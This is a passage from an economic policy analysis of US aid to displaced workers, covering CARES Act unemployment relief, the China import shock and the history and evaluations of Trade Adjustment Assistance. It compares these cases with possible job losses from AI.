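The law passed quickly, but the money was slow to reach many people. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General found that, after the CARES Act passed, states took an average of 25 days to start paying the supplement, 38 days for PUA and 50 days for the extra weeks of benefits. Many individuals waited much longer than these averages, which measure only when each programme started paying. By the end of April, states had paid only 47 percent of the initial claims filed in 2020. The first PUA payment typically contained six or seven weeks of back pay. Workers who waited at least a month longer than others for their benefits cut their spending by 10 percentage points more.

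The inspector general blamed outdated computer systems, too few staff, and federal guidance that was late and unclear. GAO reports that one state was running its unemployment system on a mainframe from the 1970s. States with modern systems started the new programmes "significantly faster", according to Route Fifty's *Labor Department IG* (2021).

States sped up payments by checking claims less, which made fraud easier. For its first nine months, PUA let applicants certify their own work history. Only 35 percent of the states that answered a GAO survey were checking government-issued identification for PUA claims in April 2020. In one sample of unemployment payments, auditors found an email address associated with more than 2,000 other payments. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* estimates that fraud cost between $100 billion and $135 billion across all the unemployment programmes, or 11 to 15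 percent of the benefits paid, and that states had recovered $1.2 billion of it by May 2023. The average of $18,500 per recipient therefore only roughly indicates what genuine claimants got.

### Why the response was so large

The number of people who lost their jobs is part of the explanation, but a comparison with the 2008 recession suggests that it isn't all of it. Romer notes that employment in February 2021 was still 9.5 million below its earlier peak, a bigger gap than at the worst point of the 2008 recession. The initial loss in 2020, over 21 million jobs, was therefore more than twice the loss after 2008. But the weekly supplement Congress added to unemployment benefits was $25 in 2009 and $600 in 2020, 24 times as much. Klein's claim implies that aid should grow faster than the number of victims, but such a steep increase suggests that something else had also changed.

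The government's responsibility for the closures is a strong candidate for explaining the relief. In an interview reproduced in the Senate Republican Leader's *McConnell on CARES Act* (2020), McConnell called the closures a "government imposed shut down", which he said made them very different from the 2008 crisis. The Congressional Record (2020) shows him telling the Senate three days later that major companies' commerce was being "crushed by their own government". Politicians' speeches don't always reveal their motives, but McConnell was a conservative leader explaining to his own side why ordinary objections to spending didn't apply. If the government orders a restaurant to close, its staff have a claim to compensation that someone replaced by software doesn't have.

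Klein gives a slightly different explanation, the absence of blame. McConnell did speak of workers who might have been laid off "through no fault of their own" (Senate Republican Leader, *McConnell on Bipartisan Coronavirus Relief*, 2020). But a closure order makes workers blameless whether it affects 20,000 people or 20 million. The pandemic can't be used to test the two explanations separately, because the job losses were both huge and caused largely by the virus and the orders to contain it.

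The pandemic also hurt business owners. The same act created both the extra unemployment benefits and the Paycheck Protection Program, which alone cost more than all of those benefits. Employers who might normally have lobbied against generous benefits had their own reasons to want the bill to pass. With AI, the owners of firms that replace workers would usually be better off, so displaced workers would lack a powerful ally.

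Uncertainty may also have increased support for relief. In March 2020, hardly anyone knew how far the closures would spread or how long they would last, which gave many workers whose jobs turned out to be safe a reason to want protection. If the insurance argument is right, support should have fallen once it became clear that most professionals could work from home and that hotel and restaurant workers bore much of the loss. No poll or experiment cited here tests whether this is why support fell.

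The government could also borrow cheaply. Romer compared the early relief packages of 30 rich and middle-income countries and found that their credit ratings predicted how much they spent, but their existing debt didn't. A country with an AA rating spent about 1.4 percent of GDP more than one with an A rating. Countries with more Covid deaths by the end of April 2020 didn't spend more. Access to credit made large packages possible, but American lawmakers could also borrow easily after 2008, so it's unlikely to explain why 2020 was different.

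Finally, lawmakers expected the emergency to end. McConnell said he hoped the shutdown would be short, and in May the White House's *April's Job Losses Show Many Workers Are Still Connected to Their Employers* described the job losses as "temporary economic sacrifices". Congress gave each programme an expiry date. A very generous benefit is easier to vote for if it will stop in four months, and easier still if most recipients are expected to be back at work by then.

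### How support fell away

The consensus didn't last long. In May 2020, House Democrats proposed extending the special unemployment benefits as part of a far larger bill, which McConnell called "totally unserious", according to WSVN's *McConnell hits Democrats' 'totally unserious' relief bill*. The $600 supplement ended in most states on July 25, when employment was still 13.0 million below its February level.

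The Senate couldn't agree on what should replace the unemployment supplement. Wyden blocked a short-term extension, arguing in the Congressional Record that states couldn't reprogramme their systems in time to prevent a gap. On August 8, President Trump bypassed Congress and authorised temporary $300 payments out of disaster funds, as the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2020) explains. Most of those payments came in September and October. There was then no supplement until January 2021, after Congress passed its December package.

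Opponents had a reasonable argument about fairness. The Heritage Foundation's *Coronavirus Unemployment Relief Shouldn't Include $600 Weekly Bonus Payment* argued that nobody should receive more in benefits than they had previously earned. Someone who kept a low-paid supermarket job could earn less than a former colleague on benefits, while running a greater risk of infection. People could object to this without blaming the unemployed. Wyden nevertheless accused opponents of saying that the situation was "the fault of the poor people". He was describing his political opponents, but if he was even partly right, people were again blaming the poor within four months, while unemployment was still very high.

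The evidence suggests that the benefits did little to keep workers at home, which was another common worry. Ganong and colleagues estimate that 840,000 more people would have been working in July 2020 without the $600 supplement, a small part of the 13 million employment gap. More than half of recipients went back to work before the supplement expired, mostly in jobs that paid less than their benefits.

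In March 2021, the American Rescue Plan extended the $300 supplement. About 8 million fewer people were working then than before the pandemic, which matches Klein's figure for a job loss the country would handle badly. The extension counts against his claim, although Congress was continuing existing programmes and the pandemic wasn't over.

In June and July 2021, 26 states withdrew early from federal unemployment programmes, when job openings had risen above their pre-pandemic level and employers were complaining of labour shortages. About two-thirds of recipients in those states lost their benefits entirely. A study of low-income workers found that over the next eight weeks, jobless workers lost an average of $1,385 in benefits, gained only $93 in earnings and cut their spending by $678.

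The remaining programmes expired on September 6, 2021. Total unemployment claims did not fall below 6 million until that month, but the government did not step in at the last minute as it had in August 2020. Large numbers of people out of work were evidently not enough to sustain the aid once most businesses had reopened and jobs were easy to find.

### Whether the pandemic is a fair comparison

One objection to using the pandemic as a model is that most of the lost jobs still existed. Of the 23.1 million people unemployed in April 2020, 18.1 million were on temporary layoff. Roughly 70 percent of those who left unemployment that quarter went back to their old employer, compared with about 20 percent in normal times. *Germany and the United States in coronavirus distress* points out that the American approach of supporting incomes rather than jobs depended on unemployment being temporary.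 A translator whose employer has switched to AI may never be recalled and might need a new occupation. A few months of generous benefits would only postpone that problem.

Yglesias (2025) notes in *It's time to take AI job loss seriously* that the share of Americans aged 25 to 54 with a job was 80.6 percent in January 2020 and 80.9 percent by June 2023. After the 2008 crisis, the share fell below 75 percent and had recovered only to 77.1 percent four years later. Yglesias attributes the difference to more aggressive policy. But the speed of the pandemic recovery is hard to interpret, because reopening a restaurant is much easier than finding new work for people whose occupation customers no longer need.

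The economist Kathryn Anne Edwards thinks the comparison is still useful. In Pitchfork Economics' *AI Job Loss Is Real. The Catastrophe Is Optional*, she points out that the economy lost 22.5 million jobs in the first five weeks of the pandemic, more than in any estimate of AI job losses she has seen, and that policy helped workers get through it. The pandemic does at least show that the government can pay tens of millions of people at short notice, and it could easily afford to pay a smaller group. Giving 8 million displaced workers the 2020 average of $18,500 would cost $148 billion, about a quarter of that year's spending on unemployment benefits. If their losses were permanent and they needed the same amount every year for five years, the total would be $740 billion.

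AI might also make that bill easier to pay. American Action Forum's *AI and the Policy Apocalypse* argues that when AI replaces a worker, the work still gets done and someone still earns the income from it. That income goes to the firm's owners instead of its staff, and the government can tax it there, though it may have to adjust its tax rates. Congress found trillions of dollars for relief in 2020 while much of the economy was shut, so it should be able to pass relief during a boom.

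This reply is convincing about affordability but much less so about politics. Congress was most generous in March 2020, when the economy was collapsing, and half the states cut off aid in summer 2021, when employers were desperate to hire. Growth may have made the aid easier to afford, but it also made the remaining unemployed look less deserving and left fewer workers afraid of losing their jobs. Partial displacement by AI would probably look more like 2021 than 2020, with a growing economy, plenty of vacancies and a minority of people who can't find suitable work.

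### The response on the five yardsticks

| Yardstick | Pandemic relief |
|---|---|
| Aid per displaced worker | Median replacement rate of 145 percent with the $600 supplement and about 100 percent with the $300, against 50 percent normally |
| Share reached | 78 percent of unemployed workers in 2020 through regular UI, against 28 percent in 2019; close to 100 percent with PUA |
| Speed | CARES Act signed within weeks of the first closures; first payments 25 to 50 days later on average |
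| Duration | About four months for the $600; up to 79 weeks for PUA |
| Compensation or restriction | Almost all compensation, with some payments to firms to keep their staff |

The share varied widely between states. Even without PUA, Vermont paid benefits to more people than it counted as unemployed, partly because people who weren't looking for work could claim them. South Dakota reached 42 percent of its unemployed workers. Both states faced the same national emergency and had access to the same federal money, so their own rules and administration must explain much of the gap.

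Speed is the only measure on which the response to a smaller shock might be better. In 2019, when state offices weren't overloaded, a typical first payment contained only about two weeks of benefits. Workers displaced gradually by AI could expect a similar wait if they qualified for regular benefits.

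## Manufacturing jobs lost to Chinese imports

The United States lost far fewer jobs to Chinese competition than to the pandemic, and it lost them over two decades rather than two months. Imports from China rose from $26 billion in 1991 to $330 billion in 2007, in constant dollars. Meanwhile, the share of working-age Americans with a manufacturing job fell from 12.6 to 8.4 percent. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimated how much of this decline Chinese imports caused, and which government programmes paid out as the jobs disappeared.

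### How the economists isolated China's effect

*The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) divides the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, groups of counties that people often commute within but seldom between. It compares zones that made the same goods as China with zones that didn't.

To measure a zone's exposure, they gave it a share of the growth in Chinese imports for each industry. A zone with 10 percent of the country's furniture jobs got 10 percent of the growth in furniture imports. They added up the industries and divided by the number of workers in the zone:

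exposure per worker = sum over industries of (zone's share of national jobs in the industry × growth in Chinese imports in the industry) ÷ workers in the zone

If furniture imports grew by $2 billion and this zone had 200,000 workers, furniture alone would add $1,000 per worker to its exposure.

Imports can also grow because Americans are buying more of everything. A housing boom might increase both furniture imports and employment at American furniture factories, which would hide the damage from Chinese competition. The economists therefore used only the import growth they could predict from China's sales to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia. If Chinese furniture was selling better in all of them, the likely reason was a change in China. For this prediction, they also used each zone's mix of jobs from ten years earlier, in case employers had already cut jobs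 in anticipation of more competition.

Each extra $1,000 of exposure to Chinese imports per worker over a decade lowered the share of working-age adults employed in manufacturing by about 0.6 percentage points. Without the correction for American demand, the estimated drop was less than 0.2 points. The corrected estimate could still be wrong if the rich countries had the same booms in demand as the United States, or if automation weakened their factories at the same time. But the zones that later faced the most Chinese competition hadn't lost manufacturing jobs unusually fast in the 1970s and 1980s, so the results probably don't just reflect a long-running decline.

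### Between 1.5 and 3 million jobs

Multiplying this effect by the total growth in Chinese imports gives a loss of about 3.2 million manufacturing jobs from 1990 to 2007. Autor and colleagues preferred an estimate of 1.53 million, because they calculated that changes in China explained only 48 percent of the variation in exposure and thought that imports driven by American demand did less harm to American factories.

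Their follow-up, *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021), covers 2000 to 2019 and doesn't make this deduction. It attributes 55 percent of the fall in the manufacturing employment rate, or 1.54 percentage points, to Chinese competition. In a working-age population of about 187 million, that would be roughly 2.9 million jobs. Klein's figure of around 2 million is between the two published results.

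These national totals are less certain than the local effects. Comparing zones shows how much worse the exposed ones did, but misses gains or losses that all zones shared. Job losses at suppliers elsewhere would raise the national total, and new jobs in exporting industries would lower it. In an earlier review, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2016) reported that such offsetting gains had yet to appear. Bertrand (2021), commenting on the follow-up, discussed how much of the national decline the shock could explain, but added that this didn't detract from the paper's focus on the lasting damage to heavily exposed communities.

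### Places regained jobs, but many workers didn't recover

The damage was worst in smaller manufacturing cities in the Southeast and Midwest. In the zone around North Hickory, North Carolina, a furniture-making centre, manufacturing provided 43 percent of jobs in 2000, and only 16 percent of working-age adults had a degree. Raleigh, in the same state, faced almost as large an increase in Chinese competition, but manufacturing provided only 17 percent of its jobs and 34 percent of adults had degrees. Autor and colleagues found that employment rates eventually recovered in zones with many graduates, partly because people moved away. In zones with few graduates, employment rates were still depressed in 2019, nine years after growth in Chinese competition levelled off.

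The latest study, *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), used employers' records to follow individual workers from 2000 to 2019. It found that exposed zones had more than replaced their lost jobs by 2019, but their populations had also grown relative to those of other zones, so the share of adults with a job was still lower. Most of the new jobs were in services such as shops, health care and schools, and about 62 percent of the extra jobs were in the lowest-paid third. Young people and immigrants starting their first American jobs filled many of them.

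People who had worked in manufacturing in 2000 did worse than the places they lived in. Autor and colleagues compared workers in zones one standard deviation apart in exposure, a fairly typical difference. By 2010, the employment rate of former and current factory workers was about 1 percentage point lower in the more exposed zone. This average includes workers whose employers never faced Chinese competition, so the effect on people who lost their jobs must have been much larger. Most of the gap had closed by 2019, but more of the workers had moved into other sectors, often for lower pay, and fewer had found work in another zone.

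The outcome depended heavily on how much a worker had earned before:

| Earnings in 2000 | What happened to manufacturing workers in exposed zones |
|---|---|
| Lowest third | Employment fell sharply, mainly because fewer moved up into well-paid jobs |
| Middle third | Employment fell, and more workers dropped into the lowest-paid third; even those who stayed in local manufacturing were less likely to move up |
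| Highest third | Employment fell in the first decade but had almost recovered by 2019 |

Besides laying off workers, factories hired fewer young people without degrees. These people had no job to lose, so they could not claim benefits for displaced workers, and counting only layoffs would miss the harm to them.

### Most of the money came from programmes for other purposes

Government payments rose in exposed zones. The table shows how much annual spending per resident rose for each $1,000 of exposure per worker, according to *The China Syndrome*. Congress created the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) programme specifically for workers who lost jobs because of imports.

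| Programme | Extra spending per resident | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Medical benefits, mainly Medicare and Medicaid | $18.27 | 32% |
| Social Security retirement benefits | $10.00 | 17% |
| Social Security disability benefits | $8.40 | 15% |
| Income support and food aid for poor households | $7.20 | 12% |
| Education and training aid, such as student grants | $3.71 | 6% |
| Unemployment insurance | $3.42 | 6% |
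| TAA | $0.23 | 0.4% |
| Other | $6.50 | 11% |
| **Total** | **$57.73** | |

Some of these estimates are imprecise. The increases in medical benefits, unemployment insurance and TAA are not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the economists had to estimate local TAA spending from state totals. But TAA paid out only about $2 per American in 2007, so it can't have replaced much of the lost income.

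These figures also allow a rough estimate of aid per lost job. The total of $58 per resident is about $85 per working-age adult. The same $1,000 of exposure lowered the share of working-age adults with a job by 0.77 percentage points, so:

extra aid per lost job ≈ $85 ÷ 0.0077 ≈ $11,000 a year

Only about $700 of this amount came from unemployment insurance and TAA, the two programmes for people who lose their jobs. The rest includes medical bills and payments to people who may never have worked in a factory. Wages also fell for people who kept their jobs outside manufacturing. In total, annual household earnings fell by $549 per working-age adult, and the extra government payments replaced only about 15 percent of that loss.

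Much of the support was for people who had stopped working. Autor and colleagues estimate that about 10 percent of those who lost employment later received disability benefits, which most recipients keep until they retire or die. To qualify, a person has to show that a medical condition prevents them from working. The benefits gave some displaced workers an income, but didn't help them find another job and gave them a reason not to look for one.

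The pattern was even stronger over a longer period. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* found that Social Security and Medicare, the health programme for retired and disabled people, accounted for 78 percent of the extra payments by 2019. Income support for poor households hardly changed.

### Why national policy missed the losses

The job losses had almost no effect on the national unemployment rate. Autor, Dorn and Hanson's lower estimate attributes the loss of 982,000 manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007 to Chinese imports, or about 11,700 a month. If each loss put someone out of work for six months, about 70,000 more people would have been unemployed at any given time. In a labour force of about 150 million, that would have raised the unemployment rate by about 0.05 percentage points.

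Many of the people affected weren't counted in the unemployment figures. Roughly three-quarters of the fall in employment in exposed zones came from people leaving the labour force, and the rest from higher unemployment. The losses didn't show up in the national employment rate either, which rose by 0.19 percentage points between 2001 and 2019 because gains in some parts of the country outweighed losses in others.

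Cutting interest rates couldn't have done much to help. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, sets short-term rates for the whole country, and a 0.05-point rise in unemployment would give it no reason to cut them. Lower rates would have encouraged spending in Houston and Miami as well as Hickory, and they wouldn't have made Hickory's furniture factories competitive with China's.

Economists were also slow to notice the damage to exposed towns. According to Autor and colleagues, they usually assumed that displaced workers would move to other industries and regions, which would spread the losses thinly. *The China Syndrome* came out in 2013, three years after the growth in Chinese competition had levelled off, so policymakers who wanted to help these towns during the worst years didn't have its evidence.

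The decline of coal mining also did lasting damage. The industry employed 263,600 Americans in 1979 and 80,400 in 2000, and employment rates in the areas that depended on it were still lower in 2006. Areas that the 2007–09 recession hit hardest did better, at least for a while. By 2016, the effect on their employment rates was less than a third of what it had been in 2009. But construction and other businesses can revive after a recession, whereas much of the demand for American coal and furniture had gone for good, so the comparison doesn't show that the national response to the recession caused the better recovery.

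### Votes and the turn to tariffs

Voters in exposed areas did eventually react. Autor and colleagues cite several studies that found nationalist and populist politicians gained more support in American and European regions where trade had destroyed more jobs. Some of this research also links the losses to political extremism. These studies compare regions, so they don't prove that Chinese competition decided a national election. But small shifts can matter when the losses are in closely contested states. In 2016, Donald Trump won the Midwestern states of Michigan and Wisconsin by less than 1 percentage point each.

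The political effects may have gone beyond people who lost their jobs. Autor and colleagues found that the odds of a worker being a native-born white man without a degree fell about 6 percent more in zones with one standard deviation more exposure to Chinese imports. Younger, more diverse workers were taking the new jobs while older factory workers stayed in the area. The researchers suggest this may help explain why some voters felt trade had cost them their traditional role, but they didn't test how the change affected votes.

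In 2018, the Trump administration began imposing large tariffs on Chinese goods, citing the damage from Chinese competition as a justification. The tariffs came 17 years after China joined the World Trade Organization and eight years after the shock had levelled off. A furniture worker laid off at 50 in 2003 would have been 65 when they began.

The tariffs raised prices for American buyers but didn't increase employment in the protected industries, according to research cited in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*. The economists who wrote the paper knew of no research that would justify using tariffs to help workers harmed by earlier imports. Even if the tariffs had created factory jobs, many would probably have gone to younger workers.

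### Little compensation, then late restriction

This was a weak response for the displaced workers. Congress created no large new programme for them, and most of the extra money came automatically from programmes for the old, sick and poor. The job losses still contributed to a major change in policy, the tariffs, which fit Anton Leicht's prediction that modest job losses can produce a backlash. But the backlash took more than a decade and did little for the people who had lost the most.

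The case supports Klein's claim that small losses get little help, but fits less well with his explanation. Many people lost their jobs because whole factories closed, which made it hard to argue that they had been bad workers, yet they still got little help. Voters might instead have blamed them for failing to retrain or move, but the studies cited here didn't measure this.

Government responsibility doesn't guarantee help either. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025) point out in *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* that the United States granted China permanent normal trade relations in 2000, shortly before imports surged. A government decision therefore contributed to the losses, as it did in the pandemic. But the connection between a trade law and a factory closing years later is much easier to dispute than the connection between a closure order and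 a shut restaurant.

Most Americans also had little reason to fear the same fate, and cheaper imports benefited nearly everyone. Autor and colleagues compared these benefits with the income losses in each zone and found that between 6 and 33 percent of the population lived in zones that lost more than they gained, depending on how much Chinese competition lowered prices. The majority therefore had no obvious need for insurance against this shock, and tariffs would have raised the prices they paid.

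### The response on the five yardsticks

| Yardstick | Response to Chinese competition |
|---|---|
| Aid per displaced worker | Very roughly $11,000 a year per lost job from all programmes, including about $700 from unemployment insurance and TAA |
| Share reached | About 10 percent of those who lost employment received disability benefits; TAA was too small to reach most displaced workers |
| Speed | Existing benefits started as people qualified; large tariffs came 17 years after China joined the World Trade Organization |
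| Duration | Unemployment insurance and TAA were temporary, while disability benefits often lasted until retirement; employment rates in exposed areas were still depressed in 2019 |
| Compensation or restriction | Limited compensation, mostly from programmes for other purposes, followed by tariffs |

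## Trade Adjustment Assistance, 1962–2022

TAA began long before Chinese competition became a serious problem. From 1962 to 2022, it offered income support, retraining and eventually wage insurance to workers hurt by imports. It probably helped many participants, but it didn't reach most of the workers it was meant for. Its political support depended more on trade deals than on how many people had lost their jobs.

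### The bargain of 1962

In 1939, the economist Nicholas Kaldor pointed out that a government could tax the people who gained from lower tariffs and compensate those who lost, so that nobody ended up worse off. Equitable Growth traces the American version of this idea to David McDonald, president of the United Steelworkers, who proposed aid for displaced workers in 1954 as a member of a federal commission on trade. The commission rejected it 16 to 1. John F. Kennedy, then a senator, introduced a similar bill, and his later promise of such aid helped him win the unions' endorsement for president.

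The Trade Expansion Act of 1962 combined lower tariffs with help for workers who lost their jobs as a result. The benefits it promised were generous. Together with unemployment insurance, the new allowances could replace up to 75 percent of a worker's old wage for a year, and for another 26 weeks if the worker was in training.

The 1980 working paper *Trade Adjustment Assistance Under the U.S. Trade Act of 1974* lists three goals for the programme: to "ease transition, compensate injury, and bleed political pressure for protectionism". The last goal mattered a great deal to presidents who wanted trade deals, because they needed the programme to win votes in Congress, whether or not it worked well afterwards.

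### How a worker got help

Suppose a furniture factory lays off a 45-year-old machine operator because its customers have switched to imports. Congress changed the rules many times, but in the early 2010s the steps were roughly these.

A laid-off worker couldn't apply for Trade Adjustment Assistance alone. Someone had to file a petition with the Department of Labor on behalf of the group within a year of the layoff. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained* (Hyman 2018) found that groups of three or more workers filed 38 percent of petitions, employers 36 percent, and unions and state career centres 13 percent each.

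An investigator in Washington then decided whether foreign competition had caused the layoffs. The factory qualified if imports had cut its sales or the company had moved production abroad. It could also qualify as a supplier or customer of another firm that met either condition. Investigators could subpoena company records.

If the investigator approved the petition, it covered everyone laid off from the plant between a year before the filing date and two years after the decision. The state got a list of the workers from the employer and wrote to invite them to a local job centre, where staff checked whether each person was eligible.

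The operator could then choose a training course, and the government would pay for it. The weekly allowance was the same as the worker's UI benefit, according to *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet 2012). Someone in full-time training could usually collect 26 weeks of UI, 26 weeks of basic allowances and 65 weeks of additional allowances, or 117 weeks in total. A tax credit also covered 72.5 percent of the cost of health insurance.

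Workers aged 50 or over could choose wage insurance instead, which didn't require training. If they took a job that paid less than their old one, the government covered half the gap:

annual payment = 50% × (old annual wage − new annual wage)

An operator whose pay fell from $46,000 to $34,000 would get $6,000 a year in wage insurance. The payments lasted for up to two years, but the total couldn't exceed $10,000 (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, 2024), so this operator would reach the limit before the end of the second year. People whose new jobs paid more than $50,000 got nothing.

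### Support that depended on trade deals

The programme created by the 1962 act helped no workers until November 1969, when the federal tariff commission approved petitions for the first time. It had rejected the previous 26. Workers had to show that a trade agreement had increased imports and that these imports were the major cause of their job loss. Equitable Growth blames language that Congress had tightened during negotiations, the commission's even stricter reading of it, and neglect by the Kennedy and Johnson White Houses. Neither president did much to fix the problem, possibly because both already had the trade law they wanted.

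Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and the government approved 1.3 million workers for assistance between 1975 and 1981. Approvals peaked at nearly 700,000 in 1980, when investigators accepted 81 percent of claims. President Ronald Reagan proposed cutting the allowances in 1981 and Congress agreed, which is the opposite of what we would expect if larger losses created more sympathy. His administration also judged claims more harshly, and the approval rate fell below 15 percent in 1981 and 1982. Far fewer people applied after that, perhaps because many thought the programme no longer existed.

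The cuts are compatible with Klein's argument, because 700,000 people were still less than 1 percent of the labour force. But they suggest that support doesn't rise steadily with the number of victims, since a group can be large enough for its benefits to look expensive but too small for most voters to fear joining it.

The programme's later expansions mostly came when a president needed votes for trade legislation:

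| Year | Change to TAA | Political occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Easier proof of harm, and a 60-day limit on decisions | Congress created a "fast-track" procedure for approving trade deals |
| 1993 | Aid for workers whose plants moved to Mexico or Canada | The North American Free Trade Agreement |
| 2002 | Aid for suppliers' workers, a health insurance tax credit, and a trial of wage insurance | Democrats demanded it in return for renewing the president's power to negotiate trade deals |
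| 2009 | Aid for service workers, longer allowances and a permanent wage insurance programme | The stimulus act passed during the recession |
| 2015 | Renewal with an expiry date | Another renewal of the president's negotiating power |

Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Firms* confirms that Congress has historically renewed and expanded these programmes alongside laws that reduced tariffs. The main exception is the 2009 expansion, which came when unemployment was high across the country. The government approved about 280,000 workers for assistance in the 2010 fiscal year, the most since 1980. This fits Klein's claim fairly well, since a national recession brought more help even for a narrow group. But the improvements expired in February 2011, and Congress took until October to restore many of them.

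The arrangement broke down once trade deals became unpopular with both parties. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that TAA had been linked to renewals of the president's power to negotiate trade deals. Its authorisation lapsed in two stages, with stricter eligibility rules returning in July 2021 and a phase-out beginning on July 1, 2022. President Joe Biden had asked for an extension, but Congress didn't pass one. With no major trade deal to approve, supporters of TAA had little to offer in exchange for votes.

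The programme now serves only people whose petitions the government approved before the lapse. It had 6,886 participants in the 2023 fiscal year and was still serving 3,110 of them at the end of that year, according to the United Steelworkers fact sheet *TAA Termination Impacts* (2024). The U.S. Department of Labor has requested $28.8 million for it for the 2027 fiscal year, down from $50.3 million in 2026. A House bill introduced in March 2026 would revive the programme, but all 29 of its sponsors are Democrats, according to LegiScan's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026).

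### Why unions called it "burial insurance"

By the 1970s, union leaders were calling TAA "burial insurance" because it paid out only after workers had lost their jobs, and the unions wanted to save those jobs. They had accepted lower tariffs in return for aid, but the government then rejected every claim for years. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, opposed the programme for a time. Unions later campaigned to keep and expand it, but they cared more about preventing tariff cuts.

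Unions put their working members first, as Olson's theory would suggest, and a tariff protected those members directly. Some unions may also have worried that better compensation would help politicians justify the next trade deal.

Conservatives and business groups also attacked the programme, calling it wasteful and fearing it would lead to a larger welfare state for all workers. The people who had most to gain from TAA had already lost their jobs, and often their connection to a union. Its most powerful supporters were presidents, who always cared more about getting trade deals, and unions, which always cared more about protection from those deals.

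The weak support also made the programme harder to run. In the 1980s, states had to apply for administrative funding every year, so they found it hard to hire permanent staff to advise workers. The 1974 act created a trust fund that was supposed to grow with imports so that the programme could expand without a new vote, but no administration ever put it into operation.

### How many displaced workers it reached

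From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. Equitable Growth compares these figures with the roughly 2 million jobs lost to Chinese competition, which makes the programme look smaller than it was because the job losses are a total for several years. If the 2 million losses were spread evenly over seven years, they would come to about 286,000 a year, and the number of workers TAA covered would be about 45 percent of that. Autor, Dorn and Hanson's lower estimate of 982,000 jobs lost from 2000 to 2007 comes to about 140,000 a year, close to the number TAA covered.

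But covering workers didn't mean helping them. D'Amico and Schochet found that only about half of eligible workers received a significant benefit, such as an allowance or training. If that was true in 2004–06, about 65,000 people a year got substantial help:

- with 286,000 jobs lost a year, the share reached was about 23 percent
- with 140,000 jobs lost a year, it was about 46 percent

Even these shares are probably too high, because some of the 65,000 had lost their jobs to imports from countries other than China. Some of the workers who received no help may have found new jobs before they needed it. Still, TAA reached fewer than half of the workers displaced by the largest trade shock in its history.

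The people it did reach got a lot. Hyman and colleagues report that the government spent $9.2 billion on 341,311 workers between 2009 and 2022, or about $27,000 each. That is more than the average of $18,500 that jobless workers received in 2020, although TAA often supported people for longer. Averaged over all displaced workers, including those who got nothing, the aid was much smaller:

23% × $27,000 ≈ $6,200, and 46% × $27,000 ≈ $12,400

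These figures are rough because they combine shares from 2004–06 with spending from later years, when the rules were more generous. Pandemic relief reached nearly everyone out of work, so its average was close to the full $18,500. If TAA is typical, small groups of displaced workers may get less help mainly because so many of them get nothing.

### Whether it helped the people it reached

Critics of TAA often cite the evaluation by D'Amico and Schochet, which the research firms Mathematica and Social Policy Research Associates carried out for the Department of Labor. The researchers couldn't randomly deny aid to eligible workers, so they compared participants from plants approved in 2005–06 with unemployment insurance claimants who weren't eligible for TAA. They matched the two groups on age, education, previous pay, years in the job, location and many other characteristics, and followed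 them for about four years.

Sixty-six percent of participants trained, compared with 27 percent of the comparison group, and participants spent an average of 80 weeks in the programme. They earned less than the comparison group while they trained, and by the fourth year they were earning either $3,300 a year less or about the same, depending on the comparison group used. Of those who had trained for an occupation and were working in the fourth year, only 37 percent had a job in that occupation.

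The researchers then added up the costs and benefits. The average participant lost $26,837, even after counting the allowances, because of lower earnings. The rest of society lost $26,965, mostly through the cost of the programme:

net social cost = $26,837 + $26,965 = $53,802 per participant

To break even, participants would have had to earn $2,124 a year more than the comparison group from the fifth year until retirement. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* used this evaluation to argue that Congress should let the programme expire.

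Hyman reached a much more favourable conclusion by comparing workers whose petitions went to different Department of Labor investigators. Some investigators were more lenient than others, and supervisors assigned petitions mainly according to who had time to take them. Similar groups of workers in the same industry could therefore have different chances of approval because of luck. If workers with lenient investigators later earned more, the most likely reason was that more of them had access to TAA.

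The calculation divides the difference in earnings by the difference in approval rates. Suppose lenient investigators approve 70 percent of workers and strict ones approve 50 percent, and the workers assigned to the lenient investigators earn an average of $10,000 more over ten years. The choice of investigator changed the outcome for only 20 percent of workers, so the estimated effect of approval is:

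$10,000 ÷ 0.20 = $50,000

The approval rates here are invented, but the $50,000 gain is about what Hyman found. Approved workers gave up roughly $10,000 in earnings while they trained, then earned more than workers who were denied. About a third of the total gain came from higher wages and the rest from more time employed. In areas with high unemployment, approval also made workers about 30 percentage points more likely to move to another commuting zone, which few factory workers did in response to Chinese competition.

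The gains faded, and after ten years approved workers earned no more per year than rejected ones. But the gains lasted in states with longer training courses. Hyman suggests that short vocational courses taught skills that soon went out of date.

### Why the two studies disagree

The $53,802 figure subtracts the cost to taxpayers, while the $50,000 figure counts only workers' earnings, so the two aren't directly comparable. When Hyman included the costs, the programme's return to society was between 0 and 9.1 percent a year, depending on how much economic harm was caused by the taxes needed to fund it. That is still better than a large loss, but much less impressive than $50,000 suggests.

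The studies also covered different periods. D'Amico and Schochet stopped after about four years, when many participants had only recently finished training. Hyman followed workers for ten years after the decision on their petition, which left much more time for any benefits to appear. The 2007–09 recession widened the difference between their results. About half of the trainees in the earlier study finished their courses after it began, whereas many people in the comparison group had found jobs before it. Hyman's data covered two decades, so one recession had less influence on the results.

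The comparison groups may matter most. People who enter a two-year course instead of looking for work may already know that their job prospects are poor. Matching them with others of the same age and education doesn't remove this difference, which would make the programme look worse than it was. Hyman avoided this problem by comparing all workers at approved plants with all workers at rejected ones, whether or not they took part.

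Hyman's method measures the effect only on borderline cases, which a lenient investigator would approve and a strict one would reject. Workers at a factory that had obviously closed because of imports might benefit more or less than workers in those cases. The data also came from only 24 states and the District of Columbia, so someone who moved outside them for work could appear to be unemployed.

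Hyman's study is the stronger evidence on whether TAA raised earnings, because cases were assigned to investigators almost at random. D'Amico and Schochet's results are still a useful warning that retraining is expensive for workers in the first few years. Someone with a mortgage and no savings may not be able to wait for higher earnings.

### Wage insurance

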